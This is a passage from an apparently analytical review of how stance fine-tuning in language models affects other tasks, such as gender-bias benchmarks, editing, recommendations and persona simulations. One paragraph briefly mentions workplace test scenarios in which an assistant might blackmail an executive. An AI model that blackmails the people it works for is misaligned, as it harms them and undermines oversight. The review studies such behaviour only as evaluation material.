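A stance might have less effect on a task because the task is far from the trained topic, or because the task leaves little room for judgement. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model gives a certain response with probability

$$p = \sigma(e + s)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $e$ is how strongly everything except the stance favours the response, and $s$ is the push from the stance. For a small push, the change in probability is approximately

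$$\Delta p \approx s\,p(1-p)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is 0.5 and close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1. With $s = 0.5$, a response with a probability of 50 per cent rises to 62 per cent, but one at 98.2 per cent rises only to 98.9 per cent. A weak effect could result from the task's distance from the trained topic, which would reduce $s$, or from the task having a clear answer, which makes $p(1-p)$ small.

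This could explain why Feng and colleagues found only small differences in overall accuracy. If one post in twenty is evenly balanced and the rest are as clear as in the example, a push of 0.5 raises the average probability by only about 1.3 points, even though it has a large effect on the balanced posts. It would help to know how often the partisan classifiers disagreed on posts that human annotators also disagreed about.

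The formula also fits the results for refusals. Without refusals in the training data, the probability of a refusal starts near zero, and even a firm belief that abortion is wrong won't raise it much. The 10 per cent of non-moral refusals raised that starting point. Both versions of the Catholic model were given the same requests, so distance can't account for the difference between 17 and 80 per cent. This is the clearest evidence that room for a response matters independently of distance.

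The workplace scenarios give more mixed evidence. An assistant will hardly ever blackmail an executive, so finding no change there is uninformative. The choice between a human and an AI system has two acceptable answers and is clearly connected to the planted story, so the model had room to change its answer, but it still behaved much as before. A better explanation for that result is that the scenario differs too much from the training documents, or that the cue was missing.

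Fine-tuning can change a model's performance even on tasks where an opinion is no help. Jo's survey-trained model did worse on the MMLU exam, and Jo suspects the multiple-choice format of the training rather than the subject of the surveys. Experimenters who see a change on a task with a single right answer should therefore suspect the format before the stance.

Open-ended work such as editing leaves far more room for a model's stance to affect the result. In models not tuned on a stance, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found a moderate correlation (0.41) between the opinion a model states and the slant it adds when improving people's posts. On atheism, however, the models' stated opinions were favourable but their edits were not.

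None of the fine-tuning experiments described here measured recommendations of films, products or organisations. A request for "a good film" has hundreds of acceptable answers but is only distantly related to abortion. A researcher could separate the effects of these two properties by asking two models, fine-tuned to take opposite stances on abortion, for film recommendations. Some requests would be open and others would specify the genre, decade and length, and each kind would include requests for films about pregnancy and films about an unrelated subject such as sailing. If only the topic's closeness to abortion matters, the models should recommend different pregnancy films however specific the request is. If the number of acceptable answers also matters, the difference should shrink as the requests become more specific, and it might appear even for sailing films when the request is open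 enough.

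## Gender-bias benchmarks after fine-tuning

A gender-bias benchmark is a convenient applied task for testing spillover because the questions already exist and a program can score the answers. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reported that fine-tuning on political conversations influenced results on such a task. But a benchmark score can change for reasons unrelated to any view about men and women, and most of the relevant fine-tuning experiments trained models on something other than a stance.

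### A pronoun and two occupations

WinoBias consists of 3,160 sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to decide which occupation the pronoun refers to. In one example, a developer argues with a designer because "she" did not like the design. "She" could be either person, but a model that associates developers with men will tend to choose the designer. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) classifies half of the sentences as ambiguous in this way. In the other half, grammar settles the answer. In the invented sentence "The developer rang the designer and thanked her", "her" can't be the developer.

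The benchmark bases its stereotypes on US labour statistics, so an occupation with mostly male workers counts as stereotypically male. An unbiased model should be equally accurate whether or not the right answer fits the stereotype. On the unambiguous sentences, Llama 3 8B was correct 98.4 per cent of the time when the answer fitted the stereotype and 91.5 per cent when it didn't.

A model's opinion on gender equality does not necessarily affect any of this. A model could argue in every conversation that women make excellent developers and still link "she" to the designer, because most developers in its training text were men. Likewise, a model trained to say that women belong at home could still interpret "thanked her" correctly.

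Mackraz and colleagues tested how much telling a model to adopt an attitude changes its answers. They measured selection bias, the difference between how often a model picks an occupation when the pronoun is male and when it is female. With a neutral instruction, Llama 3 8B's selection bias averaged 27.8 percentage points. An instruction to promote gender equality lowered it to 25.8, and an instruction to embrace misogyny raised it to 32.8. The five-point increase is small for such an explicit instruction, although the model's safety training also interfered with nearly 4 per cent of the questions. Fine-tuning could have a larger effect than a prompt, but fine-tuning on a few hundred answers about abortion is unlikely to.

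Stated attitudes and associations can move in opposite directions. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) measured racial rather than gender bias in Llama 3 70B before and after its training as an assistant. Explicit bias fell from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent, but the model became more likely to associate the word "black" with guilt and weapons.

### Questions without enough information

BBQ has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine attributes, including gender, age, race and religion. In one item, parents are choosing between two preschools, one with a male teacher and one with a female teacher. The question is who is a bad preschool teacher, and the options are the male teacher, the female teacher and "not answerable". The text gives no reason to prefer either teacher, so the item is ambiguous and "not answerable" is correct. In the disambiguated version, the male teacher has more experience and the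 female teacher has bad reviews, so she is the correct answer. Both versions are also used with "good" in place of "bad".

To answer correctly, a model only has to determine whether the text answers the question. A stance on whether men should teach small children could matter when the model guesses, because it then has to name one of the two people.

The usual bias score for ambiguous items is

$$s = (1-\text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_a}-1\right)$$

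where $n_s$ is the number of answers that fit the stereotype and $n_a$ the number that go against it. The second factor is the lean among the answers. It is 1 if every answer fits the stereotype, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. The first factor is the share of items on which the model names someone, because "unknown" is always correct on an ambiguous item.

Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous items before and after fine-tuning. The table gives hypothetical answers from before fine-tuning and three possible results afterwards.

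| Model (invented) | "Unknown" | Fits stereotype | Goes against it | Lean among answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80 | 14 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| After: answers more often | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After: answers more often, leans less | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After: answers less often, leans more | 95 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the score rises from 0.08 to 0.20 even though the proportion of the model's answers that fit the stereotype stays at 70 per cent. The only change is that the model commits to an answer more often. In the third row, the score rises even though the lean towards the stereotype has halved, and in the last row it falls even though every answer now fits the stereotype.

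The reason is easier to see after multiplying out the formula. With $N$ items in total, it reduces to

$$s = \frac{n_s-n_a}{N}$$

The score is the surplus of stereotyped answers as a share of all items. It is a sensible measure of what users will encounter, since 35 stereotyped answers are worse for them than 14, but a poor measure of whether the model's view of men and women has changed.

Stance training is especially likely to cause this problem because it teaches a model to commit to an answer. A neutral control that learns the same habit would reveal the rise in score. Comparing two copies trained on opposite stances helps only partly, because it cancels the rise they share, but greater willingness to answer still widens the score gap caused by their different leans. For example, if one copy has a lean of 0.5 and the other 0.3, their scores differ by 0.04 when both answer 20 per cent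 of the items and by 0.10 when both answer half of them.

Experimenters should report how far a model's answers lean toward or against stereotypes separately from how often it answers "unknown". *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) does this for models that had not been fine-tuned on a stance. It reports a refusal rate and, from the remaining answers, a stereotype score where 0.5 is neutral. Grok-4.1 averaged above 0.82 and rarely refused. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156 on question answering, a strong lean against stereotypes, but the measured bias depended heavily on the task format.

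The lean also has weaknesses. If 14 of 20 answers fit the stereotype, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 50 to 90 per cent, so the invented model might have had no lean before fine-tuning. A model that answers more often also answers different questions, perhaps ones where the stereotype is weaker. Comparing the two models only on questions both answered would avoid this problem but make the sample even smaller.

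### Training on text by queer people

*Towards WinoQueer* (2022) describes an early test of whether training on one kind of prejudice reduces another. Felkner, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and SpanBERT, two older models that fill in blanks, on text about LGBTQ+ issues. One dataset had about 2.9 million tweets, mostly found through hashtags and the bill numbers of anti-transgender legislation, and the other had 90,495 news articles. The tweets expressed a broadly consistent attitude but were not written to argue for it.

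Their benchmark, WinoQueer, pairs sentences such as "James held hands with her" and "James held hands with him". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the straight version a higher probability, so 50 means no preference. They also guessed that models trained on queer perspectives would show less gender bias. To test this, they trained each model further to resolve pronouns, then compared its performance on "she" and "her" with its performance on "he" and "him" as a ratio, where 1 means equal performance.

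| Model | WinoQueer: original | News | Tweets | Pronoun ratio: no added text | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 73.8 | 57.3 | 55.3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| BERT large | 76.3 | 70.3 | 71.8 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SpanBERT base | 46.0 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| SpanBERT large | 48.4 | 56.3 | 44.0 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Training on either dataset greatly reduced BERT's preference for the straight sentences, especially in the smaller version. The results did not support the guess about men and women, since the pronoun ratio got slightly worse in seven of eight comparisons and stayed the same in the eighth. Felkner and colleagues call these results inconclusive at best, which seems right. The changes are only one or two hundredths, and the eight comparisons aren't independent because the same four models without added text serve as the baseline for both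 datasets. There was also no control trained on tweets about another subject, and such training might have reduced the ratio just as much.

The failure is less surprising given that the pronoun test compares how well a model handles male and female pronouns. A more favourable view of gay couples doesn't help it work out who "she" refers to. In the terms used for spillover, WinoQueer is close to a directly related query, while the pronoun test is an applied task on a neighbouring subject.

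Fine-tuning can also change scores on such benchmarks without conveying any explicit view. *From Showgirls to Performers* (Bartl and Leavy, 2024) replaced gendered words such as "newsmen" with neutral ones such as "reporters" in ordinary web text, news and encyclopedia articles. One version also changed "he" and "she" to "they". Fine-tuning three models on about half a million tokens of this text reduced their stereotyping overall. The text didn't argue for equality, so the improvement probably came from the wording. If liberals use more neutral wording than conservatives, fine-tuning a model on liberals' writing to teach it a stance could produce the same improvement through word choice alone.

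Benchmarks that treat gender as binary can also miss changes in bias. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) found that training a model as an assistant can amplify bias against transgender and nonbinary people, a kind of bias that popular benchmarks hardly cover. A stance on transgender rights could therefore change how a model treats these groups without changing its WinoBias score.

### Training on BBQ itself

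In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used DPO to train models on 3,847 of BBQ's gender questions. They then tested the models on 961 other gender questions and on nine attributes outside the training data, treating transgender identity as separate from gender. For each training question, they paired the correct answer with each of the two wrong ones, so the training rewarded correct reading and contained no opinions on gender.

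Accuracy rose on every attribute when ambiguous and disambiguated questions were combined. The average gain on the nine untrained attributes was 13.0 points for Mistral 7B, 5.9 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The results differ when the two kinds of question are scored separately. The table shows these changes, in percentage points, for the held-out gender questions and four other attributes.

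| Attribute | Ambiguous: Mistral | Llama | Qwen | Disambiguated: Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 | +29.6 | +10.6 | +8.1 |
| Race or ethnicity | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 | +25.5 | +3.5 | +1.3 |
| Disability | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 | +26.7 | +9.1 | +4.9 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | −5.6 | −0.2 | +33.2 | +12.6 | +7.4 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 | +25.1 | +20.3 | +8.8 |

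(For Qwen on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation, the paper prints −2.1. That doesn't fit its own overall accuracy figures, and the starting value seems to belong to the row for transgender identity. The corrected change is −0.2.)

Paraschou and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy on ambiguous questions as bias spilling over from one attribute to another, but accuracy doesn't show whether the wrong answers fit a stereotype. After training, Llama named someone in 57 per cent of the ambiguous questions about appearance, up from 42 per cent. The study doesn't report whom it named, so the bias score could be anywhere from −0.57, if none of these answers fitted the stereotype, to 0.57, if all of them did. The model may simply have become more likely to name a person, since its accuracy on the disambiguated questions about appearance rose by 20 points.

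However, the training didn't reward a general habit of naming people. Half of the training pairs favoured "unknown" over a person, and only a quarter favoured a person over "unknown". On most attributes the models also got better at recognising when a question had no answer. So they seem to have learned to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones for gender and race, but not for appearance. This may be because a description of someone's weight or height looks more like evidence than a mention of their gender does. Reading the models' answers would help to test this explanation.

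The drop on physical appearance is statistically significant in all three models, but the test treats each question as independent, and many BBQ questions are variants of the same item, like the preschool one. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully separate what the models learned about content from what they learned about the format. A control trained on ordinary reading questions with a "not answerable" option would help separate the two.

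Fine-tuning on data that expressed no opinion moved accuracy by more than ten points in both directions on attributes the data never mentioned. A five-point change on BBQ after training a model to take a stance on abortion or immigration could therefore easily come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the stance.

### From short completions to bedtime stories

A model can do better on a benchmark without behaving differently in ordinary use. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (2026), Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to reduce gender bias, using more than 12,000 examples from five bias datasets, including WinoBias and BBQ.

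They tested the models on short openings such as "My friend is a nurse", which the models had to continue. Another model labelled each of 60 continuations per occupation as female, male or neutral, and the score for an occupation was

$$b = \frac{n_F-n_M}{n_F+n_M+n_N}$$

A score of 1 means every continuation was female, and −1 means every continuation was male. Fine-tuning moved Llama's score for "electrician" from −0.90 to −0.17.

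Neutral continuations count in the denominator here, so this score has the same ambiguity as BBQ's. The electrician would score −0.17 if 50 continuations were neutral and ten were male, but also if none were neutral, 35 were male and 25 were female. Only the second case would mean that the model had become more likely to make the electrician female. The continuations became more neutral overall, so part of the fall must come from avoiding gender.

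Bouchouchi and colleagues then asked for two kinds of longer text about the same occupations. Fine-tuning reduced Llama's bias from 0.28 to 0.08 in short reading texts for people learning English, but did not reduce it in bedtime stories. On this scale, 0 means that all occupations have the same gender balance.

They suggest that the training doesn't generalise to the more complex task. The difference may also depend on how easy it is to stay neutral. A text for learners can say that a nurse works in a hospital and helps people, but a bedtime story usually needs a character with a name and a pronoun. If the training mainly taught the model to avoid mentioning gender, it would help little in stories, where that is awkward. Counting female, male and neutral stories separately would test this.

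Either way, 12,000 examples aimed directly at gender bias left the stories as stereotyped as before. A few hundred examples about another subject are presumably even less likely to change them. However, if stance training changes the sort of character the model plays, it might affect stories more than examples of correct answers do, because an author's outlook shows in the people they invent.

The researchers also measured encoded bias, meaning gender associations in the model's internal representations, whether or not they appear in its text. At each layer, they found the direction that separates words such as "woman" and "she" from "man" and "he", then measured how far each opening, such as "My friend is a nurse", lies along it. After fine-tuning, the occupations were slightly less spread out along this direction, but still more spread out than along random directions. The occupations further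 towards the female end were also those that had more female continuations before fine-tuning.

Removing this direction from the original Llama model during its calculations cut the bias in its short continuations from 0.44 to 0.08. This is good evidence that the model uses the association when it writes and doesn't merely store it. In the fine-tuned model, the bias returned to 0.39 when the prompt asked it to describe the person the way people spoke in the 1950s. That is only limited evidence that the model still holds stereotypes, because the prompt openly asks for old gender roles, and a model with no stereotypes of its own should still know what people said then.

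### Four stages of one model

Most assistants go through several rounds of fine-tuning, and gender associations can change in each. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examines OLMo 3 7B, whose developer publishes the training data and intermediate versions. It compares the base model with the versions after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

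Each version of the model wrote stories about people in 15 occupations from prompts that didn't specify gender, and a classifier labeled each character's gender. The results are odds ratios relative to the base model. The middle column applies these ratios to a hypothetical case in which half of the base model's characters are female.

| Version | Odds ratio for a female character | Share if the base model's were 50 per cent | 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio |
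|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 70 per cent | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| DPO | 2.77 | 73 per cent | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 76 per cent | 2.14 to 4.62 |

Gadhia and colleagues describe a steady increase from stage to stage, but the intervals overlap so much that only the increase from the base model is well established. Some of the jump after supervised fine-tuning may come from a difference in prompts. The base model doesn't follow instructions, so it had to continue a description in the first person, while the later versions were asked for a story.

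Stereotypes remained after fine-tuning. Compared with an artist, a secretary had about eight times the odds of being female, and a carpenter had less than a hundredth. Raising the odds of a female character equally across occupations makes some occupations less stereotyped and others more so. Suppose that the base model makes 23 per cent of its engineers and 90 per cent of its nurses female. With an odds ratio of 3.14, these shares become 48 and 97 per cent. Scores would improve greatly on a benchmark of mostly male occupations and worsen on one of mostly female occupations. Bouchouchi and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting a model's average gender balance before measuring how much occupations differ.

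The training data don't obviously explain the shift. Female words such as "she" were only 7.7 per cent more common than male ones in the supervised fine-tuning data, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. So counting words in a stance dataset would not reliably predict its effect on gendered writing.

Another effect appeared only when the prompt stated the person's gender. Stories about men became more varied in content at every stage, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. The variety of stories about women rose by 0.27 standard deviations after supervised fine-tuning, but no significant gain remained after the later stages. No pronoun benchmark would detect this difference, since the pronouns are correct in stories about both men and women.

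### Whether earlier bias survives later training

When a developer trains a stance into a model and then trains the model again for a particular job, the stance may affect how it does that job. Research on the bias transfer hypothesis tests a similar possibility, that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining cause harm after it has been adapted to a task.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found little transfer of gender bias from a pretrained model to the classifier fine-tuned from it. They trained RoBERTa to identify occupations from about 400,000 online biographies, after removing the pronouns. The trained classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". The disparities hardly changed when they started from models whose gender associations they had reduced or scrambled.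 Even models trained from random weights, with no pretraining, showed nearly the same pattern across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

The biographies explained the disparities better than the model's earlier bias did. A 10 per cent increase in the share of an occupation's biographies using "she" was associated with a 6.5 per cent rise in the ratio of correct classifications for women to those for men. A large reduction in the model's earlier bias was associated with a change of only 0.5 per cent in that ratio. Earlier bias mattered more on a second task, detecting toxic comments, but still less than the task data. Steed and colleagues also balanced the number of male and female biographies, but the disparities stayed almost the same, presumably because the biographies still described men and women differently.

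*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports more lasting effects. When a model was fine-tuned with an objective that penalised bias and then trained on other tasks without that objective, some of the benefit remained. This method resembles stance training more than scrambling weights does, because its first step was itself fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues regard their own results as broadly compatible with the paper's. The small differences that Feng and colleagues found between left-trained and right-trained classifiers are also consistent with it, because some effect of the political training remained after training on tens of thousands of labelled examples.

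Mackraz and colleagues studied models adapted by prompting alone. For each occupation in WinoBias, they compared a model's selection bias when it was predicting text with its bias when it answered multiple-choice questions. The correlation was at least 0.94 in all four models, and it stayed at 0.92 or above when the prompt asked for fair or biased behaviour. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), a follow-up from the same company, Apple, found correlations of at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion. None of the debiasing prompts in that study worked consistently across models and tasks.

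These findings conflict less than they seem to. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on hundreds of thousands of examples that contained their own stereotypes. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the same associations remain. Differences in measurement also explain some of the disagreement. Earlier studies often used one set of prompts to measure a model's associations and another to measure its behaviour. Bouchouchi and colleagues used identical prompts for both and found that the two were closely related, including after fine-tuning.

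The result of Steed and colleagues implies that heavy training on a later task would remove most of a tuned stance's influence on that task, and that any bias in the task data would matter more. The results on prompting apply when users give the stance-tuned model a task directly, as most users of an assistant do. Any change that stance training made to the model's gender associations would then probably show in its answers. Neither result shows whether stance training changes those associations.

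The size of a model's bias can change even when the correlation is high. Llama 3 70B's selection bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points when it answered multiple-choice questions instead of predicting text, yet the correlation was 0.94. The order of the occupations was similar, but the gaps between men and women were smaller. If training a model to defend women's rights halved the gap for every occupation, the correlation with the starting model would be 1, so reporting only the correlation would hide the change.

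## Observations of models not tuned on the stance

Further evidence on advice, editing and recommendations comes from models not fine-tuned on a stance, tested either as released or with a prompt that assigns them a persona. These studies can show that a model's opinions match its behavior, but not what fine-tuning on a stance would do, because the same earlier training produced both. A mismatch is equally inconclusive, because fine-tuning that changed the opinions might also change the behavior.

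### Stated values and chosen actions

Psychologists use the term value-action gap for the difference between what people say they value and what they do. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for the same gap in language models. They combined 12 countries, 11 topics such as work and religion, and 56 values such as equality, loyalty and social power. For each of the 7,392 combinations, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. Shen and colleagues then asked seven models whether they agreed with each value and, in a separate prompt, which of the two actions they would take.

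The models' choices contradicted their stated views in 14 to 19 per cent of the combinations. Shen and colleagues nevertheless call the gap substantial, because they measure it with an F1 score, which is equivalent to

$$F_1 = \frac{2d}{2d+m}$$

Here $d$ is the number of combinations in which the model both rejected the value and chose the action against it, and $m$ is the number of mismatches. The score excludes combinations in which the model endorsed a value and acted on it, which are the large majority. The table shows four of the models, with F1 scores averaged over the 12 countries.

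| Model | Endorsed the value, chose the action against it | Rejected the value, chose the action for it | Mismatches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14 per cent | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15 per cent | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15 per cent | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19 per cent | 0.18 |

A rough calculation from these figures shows how well each model's stated views predicted its choices. GPT-4o-mini chose the action that supported a value about 93 per cent of the time when it had endorsed the value, and about 50 per cent of the time when it had rejected it. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the figures are about 99 and 90 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's stated views were therefore a useful guide to its choices, while GPT-3.5-turbo chose the supporting action almost regardless of what it had said.

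Some of the mismatches may not be contradictions. One model endorsed loyalty in American religious life, then selected an action in which someone publicly criticises members of their religious group over a disagreement, which a loyal member might well do. When people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 actions, they judged only 88 per cent correct. Badly written actions could therefore account for much of a 15 per cent mismatch rate.

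Picking one of two ready-made actions is still much like answering a questionnaire. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested models on written advice instead, using 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for guidance. For each scenario, a model stated whether the advice should encourage each of ten values, such as security, tradition and achievement, discourage it or stay neutral. The model wrote the advice in a separate task, and a judge model labelled the values in it.

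Comparing GPT-4o's stated values with its advice gave an F1 score of 0.451, averaged over the three labels. Random labels would score about 0.30. On a second measure, the two sets of labels were 0.17 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to a one-step difference, such as from "encourage" to "neutral", on about three of the ten values.

The method probably exaggerates this gap. A short reply can't address ten values, and Rakshit and colleagues count any value that the advice leaves out as neutral. Their F1 score, which is averaged over three labels, is also low for values that a model nearly always endorses. Suppose a model states that all 100 replies should encourage benevolence, and 90 do but ten don't mention it. F1 is 0.95 for "encourage" and zero for the other two labels, so the average is only 0.32. This may be why GPT-4o scored close to chance on benevolence, a value it endorsed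 often.

When Rakshit and colleagues had GPT-4o write out four steps of reasoning before answering, its score for following its stated values fell from 0.451 to 0.422. In a comparison on 500 of the scenarios, the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B also fell, by about 0.04 each, while Gemini-3-Flash's rose by 0.02. GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of the advice. A stance could therefore appear in a fine-tuned model's reasoning without affecting the reply, so a test for spillover on an advice task should score the reply.

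### Editing and recommending

The editing study mentioned earlier, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine models improve people's posts on contested topics while preserving each post's voice and meaning. Classifiers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers subtracted the original post's score from the edited one's. The main analysis excludes edits that switched sides, since a user would be unlikely to publish them.

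Gemma 3 12B, the model described in most detail, shifted the posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The topics included abortion, feminism, climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Hardly any political position favours both candidates, so some of the shift probably comes from a general tendency to make posts sound more enthusiastic, though that tendency can't explain the exception for atheism.

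The correlation of 0.41 between stated opinions and edits means that the opinions account for about 17 per cent of the variation in the edits. The models mostly had similar opinions and made similar edits, so the correlation must come largely from differences between topics. It is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would edit posts on abortion differently if it opposed abortion rather than supported it.

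As a check on the method, the researchers added ideological viewpoints to the models' instructions. The shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. Since only the viewpoint changed, this is experimental evidence that a prompted stance can affect editing, even when the instructions say to preserve the meaning. But the viewpoint stays in the prompt while the model edits, so the model may treat it as part of the instructions. Giving the same posts to two models fine-tuned to take opposite stances on abortion would show whether a trained stance has the same effect.

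Small edits can add up when many people read one another's edited posts. In a simplified version of the researchers' mathematical model, everybody starts with the same opinion $x_0$ and AI edits every post. Each edit moves the post's opinion a little way towards $\nu$, the opinion that the AI treats as neutral. People's opinions then settle at the value $x$ that satisfies

$$x = \lambda x_0 + (1-\lambda)\left[m x + (1-m)\nu\right]$$

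where $\lambda$ is the weight people give to their original opinion and $m$ is the share of a post's opinion that survives editing. Suppose $x_0$ is 0.5, $\nu$ is 0.8, $m$ is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.2. One edit then moves a post by 0.03, but opinion in the network settles at about 0.59, a shift nearly three times as large. A spillover effect too small to notice in a single edited post could therefore still matter.

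A slant in a finished product can come from the model's instructions rather than its weights. The researchers also examined X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the Grok model adds context to users' posts. Grok's context agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice ones. The researchers traced this difference to one guideline in X's instructions to the model.

Recommending posts is a different task from editing them, because the model leaves the text alone and decides only what people see. Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, asked GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to choose ten posts out of 100 from Twitter/X, Bluesky or Reddit. They used six prompts, which asked for popular or informative posts, for example, and ran each combination of model, platform and prompt 100 times. In total, the models chose 54,000 posts from the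 540,000 shown to them. (The paper's abstract gives the larger number as the number of selections.)

The researchers could estimate authors' politics only on Twitter/X, where they had two other models infer them from profiles and sample posts. Authors who appeared left-leaning wrote 17.9 per cent of the posts on offer and received about 27 per cent of the recommendations, a rise of 9.0 percentage points. The share of authors who appeared right-leaning fell by 4.2 points, from 43.4 per cent to about 39 per cent. Right-leaning authors therefore still received more of the recommendations than left-leaning authors, although Pagan and colleagues write that the recommendations invert the platform's political composition.

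The gender differences were smaller. Claude reduced women's share by about 4 points, while GPT-4o Mini and Gemini raised it by 1 or 2. All three models favoured left-leaning authors, so a political tilt in recommendations evidently doesn't come with a consistent tilt on gender.

Pagan and colleagues did not measure the models' opinions, so it is unclear whether the political tilt has anything to do with them. The models saw only the text of each post. When the researchers trained a separate program to predict which posts the models would choose, the author's politics contributed almost nothing directly to the predictions. The best predictors were how polarised a post was, its topic and its toxicity. The models may therefore have preferred polarised posts about the news, and left-leaning authors in this sample may have written more of them.

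The advantage of left-leaning authors also depended heavily on the prompt. It almost disappeared when the prompt asked for popular posts, and was about 17 percentage points when the prompt asked for posts that would provoke debate. (The paper prints 0.167 percentage points, but this is presumably a proportion, since the average it reports is 9.0.) The political tilt was also among the strongest when the prompt said only "Rank these posts". This fits the idea that a vague request leaves more room for a model's own preferences, though the model could prefer a kind of writing rather than a political side.

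### Playing a character

A model can portray groups of people in ways that don't match what it says about them. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, tested this with four decisions, including whether to leave home before a possible flood and whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber. They first told a model what a person had decided and asked for that person's most likely gender, race or political ideology, allowing "unknown" as an answer. They then had the model invent 100 people from each group and make the decision in the role of each person.

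Their measure is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates of a given decision. It is 0 if all groups have the same rate, and 1 if everybody in one group makes the decision and nobody in another does. Three kinds of group and four decisions gave 12 cases. The table shows how many cases had a statistically significant difference, and the average difference over all 12.

| Model | Asked directly: cases | Average | In character: cases | Average |
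|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 | 0.808 | 2 | 0.069 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 | 0.741 | 10 | 0.549 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 0.000 | 9 | 0.513 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.083 | 11 | 0.549 |

GPT-4o's characters differed by race and politics far more than people do. Ninety-nine out of 100 Asian characters obeyed official advice to stay away from a protest, while none of the Black or Native American characters did. Of the 200 conservative characters, 198 chose to become plumbers.

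Part of the contrast between answers and decisions comes from the available options. GPT-4o's average of 0.083 when asked directly, or one twelfth, comes from a single case in which it always answered "politically liberal". In the other cases it apparently answered "unknown". The characters couldn't answer "unknown" and had to decide. As with the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a model that avoids guessing will look unbiased until a task forces it to choose.

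The instructions for inventing the characters also encouraged stereotypes. For example, they asked the model to describe how likely the person was to evacuate, so a stereotype could enter the description before the character made a decision. When Li and colleagues removed this request, GPT-4o's characters no longer differed significantly by gender or race in the flood scenario. GPT-3's low score in character isn't a sign of fairness, because most of its characters made the same decision whoever they were.

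These decisions show that direct questions can miss associations that affect a model's fiction or simulations. If fine-tuning a model on a stance changed how it portrays conservatives or women, asking it about those groups might not reveal the change. The decisions don't show a model acting against its own opinions, because they belong to invented people.

The characters in this study had detailed descriptions and faced only four decisions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, used short persona statements and 226 questions of three kinds, which asked for opinions, decisions and social judgements. They varied 57 attributes one at a time, such as gender or willingness to take risks. All the questions offered two answers, A and B, and the researchers measured how much a change of attribute altered the log odds of A:

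$$d = \log\frac{p(A \mid \text{persona 1})}{p(B \mid \text{persona 1})} - \log\frac{p(A \mid \text{persona 2})}{p(B \mid \text{persona 2})}$$

This corresponds to the push $s$ in the earlier formula for a task's room for judgement. A log-odds measure can therefore detect a persona's influence even when one answer is nearly certain and the probabilities hardly move.

Zhou and colleagues compared these effects before and after further training in seven pairs of small open models. Multiplying every persona effect by the same number was a fair approximation of the change. If it were exact, a researcher could measure the change on opinions and apply it to decisions, but the effects also changed unevenly. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, yet it weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. Using a separate multiplier for each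 combination reduced the typical prediction error on new questions only slightly, from 1.05 to 1.01 in log odds, and the improvement was clearly significant only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5.

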